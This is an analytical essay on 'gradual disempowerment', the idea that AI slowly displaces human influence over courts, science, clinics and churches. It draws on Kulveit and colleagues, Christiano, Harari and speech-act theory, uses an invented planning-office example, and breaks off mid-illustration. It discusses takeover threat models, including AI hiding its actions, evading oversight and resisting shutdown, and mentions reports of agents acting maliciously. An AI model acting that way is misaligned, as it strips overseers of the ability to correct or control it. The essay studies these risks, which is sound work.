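# Gradual Loss of Human Influence as AI Takes Over the Work of Law, Science, Medicine and Religion

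## What the argument claims and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which people slowly, and perhaps permanently, lose their influence over the institutions they live under because AI has replaced them inside those institutions. Influence here means how much people's wishes change what an institution does. The term comes from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, who set the idea out at length in January 2025.

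The argument is that AI that handles words better than people do could displace people from law, science, medicine and religion one task at a time, without an attack or seizure of power, until human wishes no longer shape what these systems do. The four fields are a good test of the argument because each is a coordination system, meaning an institution through which many strangers act on shared rules, findings or beliefs. Each also relies largely on words, in statutes, papers, diagnoses and scriptures.

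The end state would look oddly normal, with courts still handing down judgments, journals appearing on schedule, clinics treating patients and congregations meeting to worship. But AI systems would write both the pleadings and the rulings. They would also run the studies, review them and choose which ones to fund. Patients would get the treatment prescribed by guidelines that no doctor wrote or could revise. Believers would take questions about doctrine to a machine whose reading of scripture had become the accepted one. People might still want a softer law or a different line of research, but their wishes would have no effect.

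Discussions of this future tend to conflate the claims that AI does the work, that AI holds the authority (recognised standing to make decisions that others treat as binding), and that people cannot take the authority back. A judge who signs rulings drafted by software has given up work but kept authority. If a statute lets the software issue the ruling itself, authority has moved too, but this is still delegation because the legislature can repeal the statute. Displacement occurs when people are no longer able, or no longer allowed, to take the role back, and only displacement on a wide scale would amount to gradual disempowerment. Evidence that AI drafts a great many legal briefs supports only the first of the three claims.

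Losing influence does not necessarily mean living badly. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of this loss could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage. The charity worries about a handover that nobody intends and few people would endorse.

### Language models and agents

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the network predicts well how passages from an enormous body of writing continue. They then train it further, on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so that it follows instructions. Any ability it has to work with contracts comes from training, since nobody writes the rules of contract law into the program.

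An AI agent is a language model with tools attached. Software treats the model's output as a command, for instance to search a database or send a message, and feeds the result back to the model as text, repeating this until the task is complete. The difference matters for institutions because a language model alone can draft a prescription, but an agent can also send it to the pharmacy once someone has given it access.

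As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and trail them by some months. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use it. Agents are less reliable on ordinary paid work, but they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects. At that time, the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

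### Takeover, misuse and unemployment

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control in a short time by force or deception. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" view and explains that it usually rests on two theses: a highly capable system could have any final goal, and almost any final goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that AI would have to improve before it could take over, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, though Axios also cited recent cases of agents acting maliciously on their own.

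The gradual scenario does not require AI systems to hide plans or resist shutdown. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the systems follow human directions and deceive nobody, but people lose influence through competition, because whoever hands over more work to AI tends to beat whoever holds back. Achieving the usual goal of AI safety research, aligned AI that reliably does what the people it serves intend, would therefore not rule out this outcome. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control of the future even if every system faithfully pursued its operators' goals.

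In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the two dangers in sequence. Phase 1 is surviving the arrival of AI that might turn on people. Phase 2 is keeping human control afterwards, in a world where AI outcompetes people at essentially everything. In his account, the gradual loss of control matters only if AI has not already turned on people, which is a fair point against treating the gradual danger as a replacement for the older worry.

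In deliberate misuse, somebody uses AI to attack computer networks or design a pathogen, or a small group uses it to capture a state, and in each case somebody's wishes prevail. If a few people end up in control and most lose it, the result is power concentration, which differs from everybody losing control. The two could be hard to tell apart early on. 80,000 Hours expects some corporations and governments to gain considerable power from AI at first, before their own control weakens.

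Of the related ideas, unemployment is the easiest to confuse with loss of influence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered an economy in which machines carry out most trade and consumption, and called it bleak but "not yet a global threat to human survival". In their account, the threat begins when automated companies can sustain and expand an economy with no people in it. People then have nothing the machine economy needs, so they lose what Critch and Krueger call trade leverage and can no longer bargain over the resources the machines use up or the waste they produce.

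It follows that a country's people could lose most of their jobs and keep their influence, as long as their votes still changed laws. The reverse is more relevant to the professions. Every judge and doctor could keep a salary and a title but lose their influence by signing whatever the software produced.

### How the idea took shape

The fear that machines will take charge is old. Kasirzadeh finds it in the writing of the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950. Critch and Krueger credit a 1951 lecture by Turing with an early form of their own argument about a machine economy.

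The modern slow version starts with *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He expected AI to make institutions extremely good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and to neglect what people care about, such as reducing actual crime. Human reasoning would become less able to compete with methods that constantly improve by trial and error, and people would gradually lose control over the levers of power. He called this "going out with a whimper", and doubted that catastrophe would come as a surprise attack by a malicious system. He also described a second scenario, "going out with a bang", in which systems that seek influence for themselves cause a sudden breakdown.

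Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, doubted that the whimper was really a separate ending. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he complained that the wording misled readers into picturing a world without robot armies, when AI would end up controlling the means of force in either scenario. Christiano largely agreed about the end state. He added that the slow phase could seem brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year or so between things going badly wrong and an open takeover. Shulman also thought the middle ground was unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose everything else.

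That exchange is still one of the better reasons to doubt that a long, quiet decline is possible, though it applies more strongly to some institutions than to others. A court's judgment binds people because somebody will enforce it, and human enforcers can refuse. So a legal system wholly beyond human influence probably requires automated force. A journal or a church needs force much less, and humans could lose their influence over it without any force being used.

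Critch and Krueger's account of lost trade leverage followed in June 2020. In April 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari added language to the argument in an essay for *The Economist*, which TimesLIVE reprinted as *Watch out humans — AI has hacked the operating system of civilisation* (2023). He argued that earlier fears had focused on machines using physical means, and that AI's command of words threatened civilisation in a way nobody had been watching for.

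Kulveit's group, which included Krueger, then gave the idea its name and its fullest statement. Their paper appeared online in January 2025. A version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) came out in July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment. The group argued that the economy, culture and the state each serve people partly because they need people to run. They said that similar arguments could be made about research and law, but did not make them.

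The argument about courts, laboratories, clinics and congregations extends the original one and needs its own evidence. There is at least one reason to expect a different outcome. People influence markets mostly through their labour and spending, and a competing firm can do without their labour. Their influence over courts comes partly from procedural rules, which can reserve a decision for a human even if a machine would make it better.

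Kasirzadeh's paper first circulated in January 2024 and appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. It describes a related danger in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some shock causes a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

The wider public came to this debate late. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described as an online panic, as millions discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Coverage of the slow scenario came the next month. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), published on 19 October, opened with the new digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had put on sale. Its summary quoted one researcher calling the scenario "a civilization-scale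 problem". A day later EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) pointed out that the 2025 paper presents a scenario without a probability or timetable.

Some of the co-authors have been less reserved individually. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. In January 2026, another co-author wrote in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Neither estimate is for gradual disempowerment alone, and the second covers the fast route as well as the slow one. 80,000 Hours, which lists the problem among those it thinks more people should work on, says it is very uncertain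 how likely any of these scenarios are.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Law, science, medicine and religion hold strangers together largely through words, so whoever writes and interprets the words has a hand in what these institutions do.
2. AI comes to do the writing and interpreting better or more cheaply than people, and the institutions hand it over.
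3. An institution that no longer needs people's work or consent has less reason to heed them, and votes, lawsuits and appeals lose their hold on it.
4. Loss of influence over one institution makes it easier to lose influence over others.
5. Nobody reverses the losses, because people fail to notice in time or no longer have the means.

The argument would still describe a serious problem if only some of its steps held. If the first three steps hold for medicine but the losses do not spread, patients would have a grave problem with their hospitals that they could still fix through courts and parliaments. If the losses spread to those institutions too, patients would lose that outside help. Permanence would make the loss an existential catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh, following common usage, defines as extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover.

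The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from AI producing the words to people losing leverage. Law clerks draft opinions for judges, and the judges still decide the cases. A defender of the argument would answer that a judge can spot a clerk's mistakes and reject the draft only because the judge knows as much law as the clerk. AI might also become able to check the draft. Raymond Douglas, another of Kulveit's co-authors, told the journalist Leighton Woodhouse, for *The Slow Way*, that if AI gets capable enough "there won't be anything that only humans can do".

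## How words hold institutions together, and what changes when AI writes them

Harari has argued at least three times since 2023 that AI's command of language will give it command of institutions, each time emphasizing a different danger. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, first published in *The Economist*, he worried mainly about persuasion. AI could write scriptures for new cults, befriend voters to change their minds, or become a single all-knowing adviser that people consult instead of newspapers. By 2024 he was focusing on AI's role inside organizations. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he told Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, that "AI bureaucrats" would be making the decisions in hospitals, schools and armies, and that people who grew up on *The Terminator* are watching for the wrong thing. He made his boldest claim at the World Economic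 Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said that AI will take over anything made of words, including the legal system, books and religion, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

### Harari's argument

Taken together, the three versions give four premises and a conclusion.

1. People rule the planet because huge numbers of strangers can cooperate, and strangers cooperate when they agree on laws, norms, stories and plans.
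2. Those things consist of language. Nobody finds human rights in DNA, and a banknote is worth something because of what bankers and finance ministers say about it.
3. AI already puts words in order better than many people do, and will soon do it better than the best.
4. AI is an agent that makes decisions of its own, whereas a printing press waits for somebody to choose what to print.
5. Therefore AI will take over whatever consists of words.

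The third premise seems sound, at least for written work, and it does not require machines to understand anything. Harari asked the Davos audience to notice the next word that came into their heads and say where it had come from. He suggested that people who dismiss AI as glorified autocomplete may work the same way themselves.

The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets. Without it, AI would only be a very good tool for producing text, like a printing press, and its owners would be in charge.

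The phrase "made of words" could mean several things. A novel consists entirely of its words. A marriage needs words too, but nobody becomes married just by writing beautiful vows. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of these a court or a hospital is more like. Philosophers and sociologists had worked on that question for decades before language models existed.

### What words do in an institution

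The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, argued against the old assumption that saying something always means stating something. A bride who says "I do" at the right moment in the ceremony is marrying, not reporting a marriage. Austin called such utterances performatives. *John Austin on performative utterances*, a short extract from the book, gives other examples, including naming a ship, leaving a watch to a brother in a will and betting sixpence on rain. Austin had heard that when a witness reports a performative, American courts admit testimony they would otherwise exclude as hearsay, because the witness is describing something a person did.

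Austin listed six conditions for a performative to work properly. The first four are that there is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, that the people and circumstances are right for it, and that the participants carry it out both correctly and completely. The last two are that the participants have any thoughts or intentions the procedure calls for, and that they behave accordingly afterwards. If one of the first four fails, the act misfires and is void, as when a ship's purser conducts a wedding in place of the captain. If one of the last two fails, the act is hollow but still happens, as when someone makes a promise without meaning to keep it.

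On a straightforward reading, this counts against a common reassurance about AI. If a machine has no intentions or feelings, it fails the fifth condition, but that would not make its ruling void. A lack of standing would. Austin imagined walking up to a new ship, smashing the bottle against it and naming it the *Mr. Stalin*, when nobody had chosen him to name it. Even if he had said the words perfectly, the ship would not have been named.

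The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes between the content of an utterance and its force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" might be a prediction, a command or a threat, and the words alone do not determine which. Force also depends on the setting, the speaker's position and sometimes the listener, since a bet that nobody accepts is not a bet. A language model can produce any amount of content, but its output has force only if people give it force.

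John Searle, a student of Austin's, tried to explain where standing comes from. A pocket knife cuts because of its shape, but a twenty-euro note buys lunch only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, calls this kind of role a status function, with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". The formula applies to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise as a contract, and a certain sort of contract as a marriage. Each status brings rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want to do.

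Searle also holds that every other institution depends on language. He thinks a tribe could have a language without having money, but that the reverse is hardly possible. This is probably the best support for Harari's second premise, but Harari leaves out Searle's condition that words create and maintain a status only as long as people accept it. That is why *Mr. Stalin* fails as a name, however well the speaker chose it. *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) agrees that institutions rest on collective acceptance, but argues that Searle overestimates the role of language in them.

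The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann developed the theory that best supports Harari. ReviseSociology's *Niklas Luhmann and Systems Theory* (2025) explains that Luhmann divided modern society into systems such as law, politics and the economy, and held that these consist of communications, not people. A judgment responds to statutes and earlier judgments, while the judge's private thoughts are outside the legal system. If that is right, every human author in a legal system could be replaced without the system losing any of its parts.

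Luhmann suggested that computers might one day take part in communication, and the sociologist Dirk Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, worked out what they would need. They would have to compare a message with others that somebody might have sent, and revise their expectations from experience. They would also have to respond to others, and correcting an error when someone points it out is a good sign of this. Today's language models do a fair amount of both. But Baecker adds that a social system falters when it has no consciousness to address, so people would still be necessary in that respect. Being necessary in this way would not guarantee them influence, since a court can address a defendant who has no say in its decision.

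The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, took a more practical view in their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. They treated language as a way of making commitments. A request invites a promise, the promise binds whoever makes it, and the other party can complain if it is broken. They thought a computer could carry these messages but could not commit itself to anything, so if a machine prints a promise, the commitment belongs to some person or organisation behind it.

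### Why better text does not bring authority

An applicant could write a planning permit in the official style, cite every regulation correctly and produce a better document than the planning office ever has, but it would have no effect, because only the planning office can grant a permit. The same is true of a brilliant judgment written by a law student or a perfectly worded prescription written by a patient. Austin calls this kind of failure a misfire. Harari's conclusion therefore does not follow from his premises, which show that AI could write whatever an institution writes, but not that anyone would be bound by it.

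In an earlier essay, excerpted in *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023), Harari observes that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess and asks what happens when the same is true of art, politics or religion. The world chess champion is still human, because engines may not enter the competition for the title. But top players now prepare with engines and rely on their evaluations, so much of what they play began as computer output.

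Harari's own examples in the *Noema* interview support the same conclusion. He told Gardels that the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States would be helpless on the savannah but is more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system, because the lawyer knows which levers to press. This is a good reason to worry about AI that already has a place inside an institution, but it doesn't show that skill gets anyone that place. He also pointed out that nuclear physicists generally take their orders from experts in ideology or theology, so the people with the most difficult knowledge are often not in charge.

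Harari could reply that ideologues rule because they are good with words, and that AI is acquiring this skill. He would have a point, since prophets and revolutionaries have talked their way into authority that no procedure gave them. Searle's account allows for this because a status needs only acceptance. But eloquent speakers also need an audience. When Pierre Lemieux discussed the 2023 essay on Econlib, he suggested that a hundred million bots arguing for a claim could make it more believable through their numbers alone. A reader replied that "attention is scarce, not text": people already produce more political argument than anyone wants to read, and the bots would struggle to get attention. Persuading the public also looks like a slow way into an established office with rules about who may hold it, and there is a quicker way that does not require AI to persuade anybody that it should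 be in charge.

### One permit and four roles

An institutional act involves four roles: drafting the text, checking it, deciding whether it becomes binding, and answering for it afterwards. In a small office, one person may do all four.

In an invented case, a family applies to add a second storey to their house. A planning officer reads the drawings, the local rules and a letter from a neighbour who fears losing the light in his kitchen, then drafts a report recommending approval. A colleague visits the site to check the report and finds that the drawings put the neighbour's house a metre too far away, so the officer adds a condition on the roof's height. The head of planning reads the file and signs it, which turns the recommendation into a permission and lets the builders start. When the neighbour appeals anyway, the head of planning has to explain the decision to an inspector, and takes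 the blame if it was wrong.

Suppose the office brings in AI, one sensible change at a time. At first the AI drafts the reports. The officers are glad, because reports are tedious and the drafts are good. Very little is at stake while the colleague still goes out with a tape measure.

Then the AI starts to summarise the applications and letters of objection as well, to help with a backlog. From then on, anyone who checks a draft at their desk is comparing it with a summary from the same AI. If the summary leaves out the kitchen, the draft will too, and the comparison won't reveal the omission.

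The council is pleased with the speed and takes on more applications without hiring more staff. The head of planning used to sign six decisions in an eight-hour day and could spend eighty minutes on each. At sixty a day, that falls to eight minutes, and the site visits stop. Disagreeing with a draft also takes longer than agreeing with it, because it requires written reasons as well as a signature. When the neighbour appeals, the AI drafts the reply from its own report.

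By this point the law has not changed, and the head of planning has the same title and powers as before. But if she had wanted the office to take kitchens more seriously, it is hard to find a stage at which her wish could have made a difference.

The office could test whether she can still judge the drafts by slipping in some with deliberate mistakes and counting how many she sends back. Her approval rate would not show this, because she might approve 99 drafts in 100 either because they are excellent or because she can no longer tell whether they are. An organisation chart would not show it either, since it shows only who signs.

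The same uncertainty has come up in a real case with much higher stakes, Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, which Harari discussed in the *Noema* interview. Everyone he had spoken to agreed that AI had become central to finding targets and that humans did the shooting, but they disagreed about how carefully humans checked the targets. Some told him that the army largely bombed what the AI picked out, with very little review by people who lacked the time or perhaps the willingness. Others said that analysts went through all the relevant data on each target, and that the AI had only drawn their attention to buildings they would never have thought to examine. Harari was not sure whom to believe, and thought practice had probably varied between phases of the war. Humans have the deciding role in both accounts, but in the first they are mostly passing on the AI's choice of whom to kill.

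### How authority becomes empty

A better version of Harari's argument gives up the idea that AI wins authority by writing well.

1. An institution's decisions bind people because people accept that certain office-holders may make them.
2. Human wishes reach those decisions only if the office-holders can understand a case well enough to reject a bad draft.
3. AI that drafts and checks faster or better than the staff leaves office-holders with less time, less practice and fewer facts of their own.
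4. Past some point they approve whatever arrives, and what they want no longer affects the outcome.
5. So authority can become empty without anyone ever transferring it.

The permit objection doesn't defeat this version of the argument, which accepts that only the planning office can grant a permit. The reader's point about scarce attention now supports the argument. A bot on the internet has to compete for an audience, but a draft in an official's tray already has one, and the official is likely to sign it because she has little attention to spare.

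Searle's account suggests why the change might go unnoticed. He remarks that status functions tend to work best when people take them for granted and don't notice them. People accept a decision because of the office and the signature behind it, and neither has changed, so builders and neighbours would treat an empty decision as they treated a considered one.

Searle also describes how authority can start to shift without any formal step. In his example, the members of a group keep saying that they had better not decide anything until they have consulted Sally. By treating her this way, they have made her their boss without any rule or appointment. Office staff who say they had better see what the AI system recommends are doing much the same thing. A legislature could also give AI standing openly, for instance by making it a legal person, but AI can gain authority through this kind of deference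 without anyone voting on it.

Harari's most useful contribution to this version of the argument is a remark about finance he made in Davos. He imagined AI creating financial devices too complicated for any human mind, so that within ten years nobody in the room would understand the financial system. People would then be like horses, which can see that they are being sold for a few shiny coins but don't know what money is. Finance ministers could keep signing things, but the second premise of the repaired argument would fail completely, and giving them more time per file would not restore it.

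The planning office's use of the software is still delegation, however careless, because the council could hire inspectors, cut the daily load or switch the software off. It would become displacement if nobody were left who could assess a roof without the software.

One might object that an official's wishes are not supposed to matter, since much of the law on public administration exists to keep officials' personal preferences out of their decisions. If an elected council sets the policy on light and the AI applies it more faithfully than tired officers did, residents may have gained influence at the expense of the head of planning, who was never entitled to it. This seems right for rules anyone can check by measuring, such as a limit of nine metres. It is less convincing for a rule against "unacceptable" loss of light, because whoever applies that rule also decides, case by case, what it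 means. The council could correct a reading it disliked if it found out, but it learns how its policy is working mostly from the planning office's reports, which in this example the AI also writes.

### Other objections to Harari

Several critics say Harari goes wrong earlier, in his account of what institutions are. In his books he calls laws, nations and corporations fictions or myths. An essay in New Politics quotes the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike, who finds this "a perverse way of stating the obvious fact" that such things are not material. You cannot touch a corporation, but that does not make it fictional like the Tooth Fairy. The essay also makes fun of a test Harari proposes in *Homo Deus*, that a thing is real if it can suffer. Rivers and rocks fail this test, although Harari elsewhere calls them objective.

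Whether a legal system is a story matters, because a better storyteller might well take over a story. If it is instead a real thing with a history, made up of offices, habits, buildings and people who expect one another to comply, a better text is only one of many influences on it. Searle shows that one can deny that institutions are fictions and still hold that language is essential to them, and that seems the most defensible position.

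A related complaint is that Harari treats books and laws only as text. Public Discourse answers the Davos talk with the philosopher Alfred Korzybski's saying that the map is not the territory. Nobody can put a glass of wine on the word "table", and people searching for the right word already know what they want to convey. The point applies fairly well to institutions. A diagnosis is made of words, but it describes a body, and if it is wrong the patient stays ill whatever is in the notes. Medicine and laboratory science therefore have a check on bad text that a planning policy or a doctrine may lack. But the check works only if somebody compares the words with the world. In the permit example, that was the purpose of the site visit, which the office dropped to save time.

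The New Politics essay also accuses Harari of contradicting himself about whether the future can be predicted. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* he wrote that nobody knows how armies or bureaucracies will function in 2050, yet his books are full of confident forecasts. The criticism also applies to the Davos talk, where he said "will be taken over" without qualification and gave no evidence that this had begun in any court or church. In his defence, he ended the talk by demanding that leaders decide now how to treat AI, which would make little sense if the outcome were already settled.

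Other critics dispute the fourth premise, that AI is an agent. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* argues that Harari confuses the tool with its users, since ChatGPT produces nothing until somebody types a prompt. That description is out of date, because an agent makes many choices after the first instruction that nobody asked for or foresaw. But the essay's underlying complaint, that talk of AI taking over hides the humans who decide how to develop and deploy it, is still persuasive. In the planning office, for example, it was the council that raised the caseload. Lemieux has a similar concern about political power. He warns that state control of AI, which he takes to be Harari's remedy, would give the machines to the people most likely to use them against the disobedient. If he is right, some empty offices would still carry out the wishes of whoever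 configured the software.

Frank Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's 2024 book, calls what AI does a simulation of thought rather than real thinking. The distinction may not matter to this argument, because an official's signature makes a simulated assessment of a roof as binding as a real one. Whether AI thinks is more relevant to who answers for a decision. An official who signs a bad permit can lose a job or feel ashamed, and it is not clear what it would mean for software to bear responsibility in that sense.

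Harari agrees that AI lacks something, and said at Davos that there is "zero evidence" AIs can feel anything, though they can describe love better than any poet. People have always argued over whether the letter of a law or a scripture should prevail over its spirit, and he expects that argument to become a conflict between humans and the machines that have mastered the letter. He hopes people will keep a place in that world, but thinks this will depend on the value they put on feelings and on wisdom that nobody can express in words.

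Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who interviewed Harari, was more hopeful. She noted that people still watch the Olympics although machines and animals outrun every athlete, and she expected to value a book by Harari above one by an AI. Harari asked in reply which financial adviser you would follow, a human with a moving life story or an AI that has none but gives better advice.

They may both be right about different things. Sports fans want to watch people compete, and some readers want books written by people, but someone applying for a permit just wants the permit. Law, science, medicine and religion each include both kinds of work. People who would happily let a machine fill in their tax return might still want a human to sentence them or sit with them when they are dying.

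Feeling protects people inside an institution less than Harari hopes, because feelings mostly reach an institution after somebody has put them into words. A victim's grief reaches the court as a statement, and a patient's pain enters the record as a number out of ten. AI can draft the statement and interpret the number. A rule that reserves a decision for a human is a firmer safeguard, and it works whether or not the machine feels anything. But the head of planning had such a rule all along, since the permit was never valid without her signature, and she also needed somebody to go and look at the kitchen.

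## Why institutions hand over work, and how people lose leverage

The invented planning office adopted AI voluntarily, to spare its staff tedious reports and clear a backlog. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in six claims, that most institutions will come under pressure to do the same and that people will lose influence over them as a result.

1. Markets, governments and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but this is not automatic.
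2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by supplying the work and thinking that the institutions run on.
3. If institutions come to need less human work and thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
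5. Institutions affect one another, so one that stops serving people can drag others with it.
6. If enough institutions drift this way together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The paper claims that institutions broadly serve people, but it does not call markets or governments just. It points out that human trafficking persists because people pay for it. It also mentions the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. The industry had to work through human employees, and one of them, the research executive Jeffrey Wigand, went public in the 1990s. AI might run such a campaign better, and whoever deployed it could train it not to talk to reporters.

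### Explicit and implicit control

Explicit control means deliberately steering an institution, for example by voting, suing or boycotting. Implicit control is the influence people have because an institution cannot run without their work and consent. A strike involves both, since workers call it on purpose but it only works if the employer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit control does the most to keep states in line with what people want, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

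Soldiers are the clearest case of people whose work gives them leverage. In Petrograd in early 1917, troops ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, so there is a limit to how badly it can treat them and their families.

Jurors have had a similar power over the law. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly after they preached in the street. The court locked the jurors up without food and then fined them, but a higher court ruled that judges may not punish jurors for their verdict. Parliament could still pass any law it liked against religious dissent, but prosecutors needed twelve jurors to agree to convict.

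Clerks apply rules to particular cases, which leaves them some room to bend the rules or refuse to apply them. They do not always use it as the public would wish. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences after the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage. She held out for more than two months, until a judge jailed her. Her deputies then issued the licences. The judge could get around one clerk fairly easily, but would have had a much harder time if every clerk in the state had refused.

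Workers who pay taxes have a more diffuse influence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money, labour and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue, need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has kept taxing its workers heavily, so it never stopped needing them.

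Much of the argument depends on whether explicit control, such as voting, can survive without implicit control. It is not obvious why a vote should count for less when the voter has no job. The paper's answer is that a state has less to lose by ignoring citizens whose taxes or service it no longer needs, and that votes only matter if officials carry out the result.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the argument that people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. Most states need little work from them, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that many police officers and civil servants have elderly parents. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people's influence if everybody were, in effect, retired, because every state so far has needed a large part of its population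 for something.

### Four pressures to hand over work

Competition is the most familiar of the four pressures that Kulveit and colleagues say push companies towards AI. If AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply, a company that requires a person to check each one falls behind a company that does not. Employees feel this pressure too. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, expected that without the tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that, at first, competition is more likely to come from a person using AI than from an AI working alone.

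AI is also cheap to copy. Each new doctor has to be trained individually, which takes about a decade. Once a company has a model that can do a job, it can run a thousand more copies day and night, paying only for the computing power.

Among a thousand clerks, a few will probably refuse a cruel order, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all comply. A forum post on military technology, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, raises the possibility that robot soldiers will follow orders that human soldiers would not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for disobedience. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, but then they, or the government that buys from them, decide in advance which orders those are, whereas the soldiers in Petrograd decided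 for themselves.

The next pressure comes from gaps in regulation. An employer who hires a person must comply with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI faced few equivalent costs. This applies more to a warehouse or call centre than to a court or clinic, where licensing rules often reserve work for people. But the person doing that reserved work can still have no more real control than the head of planning had. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that the European Union's AI Act calls for effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to override them. They complain that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do this for every decision.

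The paper calls the last pressure anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. The supply of skilled people then shrinks before AI is ready to replace them, which makes AI more necessary.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German companies in mid-2026 how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31.3% expected to hire fewer people and 5.5% expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced staff would rise, since somebody has to check what the AI produces, but 24.9% of managers expected to hire fewer of them too, and only 10.1% expected to hire more. Over 60% of managers expected no effect on hiring at each level.

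In an experiment, Rost and Stephany also asked half the managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in routine work, such as maintaining data, and the other half to imagine that need in work that takes judgement. On a five-point scale of willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, the managers who imagined the judgement work scored about half a point lower. Managers were therefore more willing to hand over the simpler tasks, on which beginners have usually learned judgement. An American employer in education and training complained of this to S&P Global (2026): "We're going to skip that start point for people."

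None of this proves anticipatory disinvestment, because companies that cut junior jobs may simply be using AI that already does the work. It is also unclear how many junior jobs have been lost. Rost and Stephany review some studies that find a decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and others where much of the effect fades after accounting for remote work or, in Germany, the recession.

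### Illustration: reading the files

Suppose an agency has 100 officials who can each read 20 files a day, or 2,000 in total. If people also write the files, the agency probably produces about that many, and officials read every one. If the agency then uses AI to draft the files and output rises to 200,000 a day, the officials can still read only 2,000, or 1% of them.

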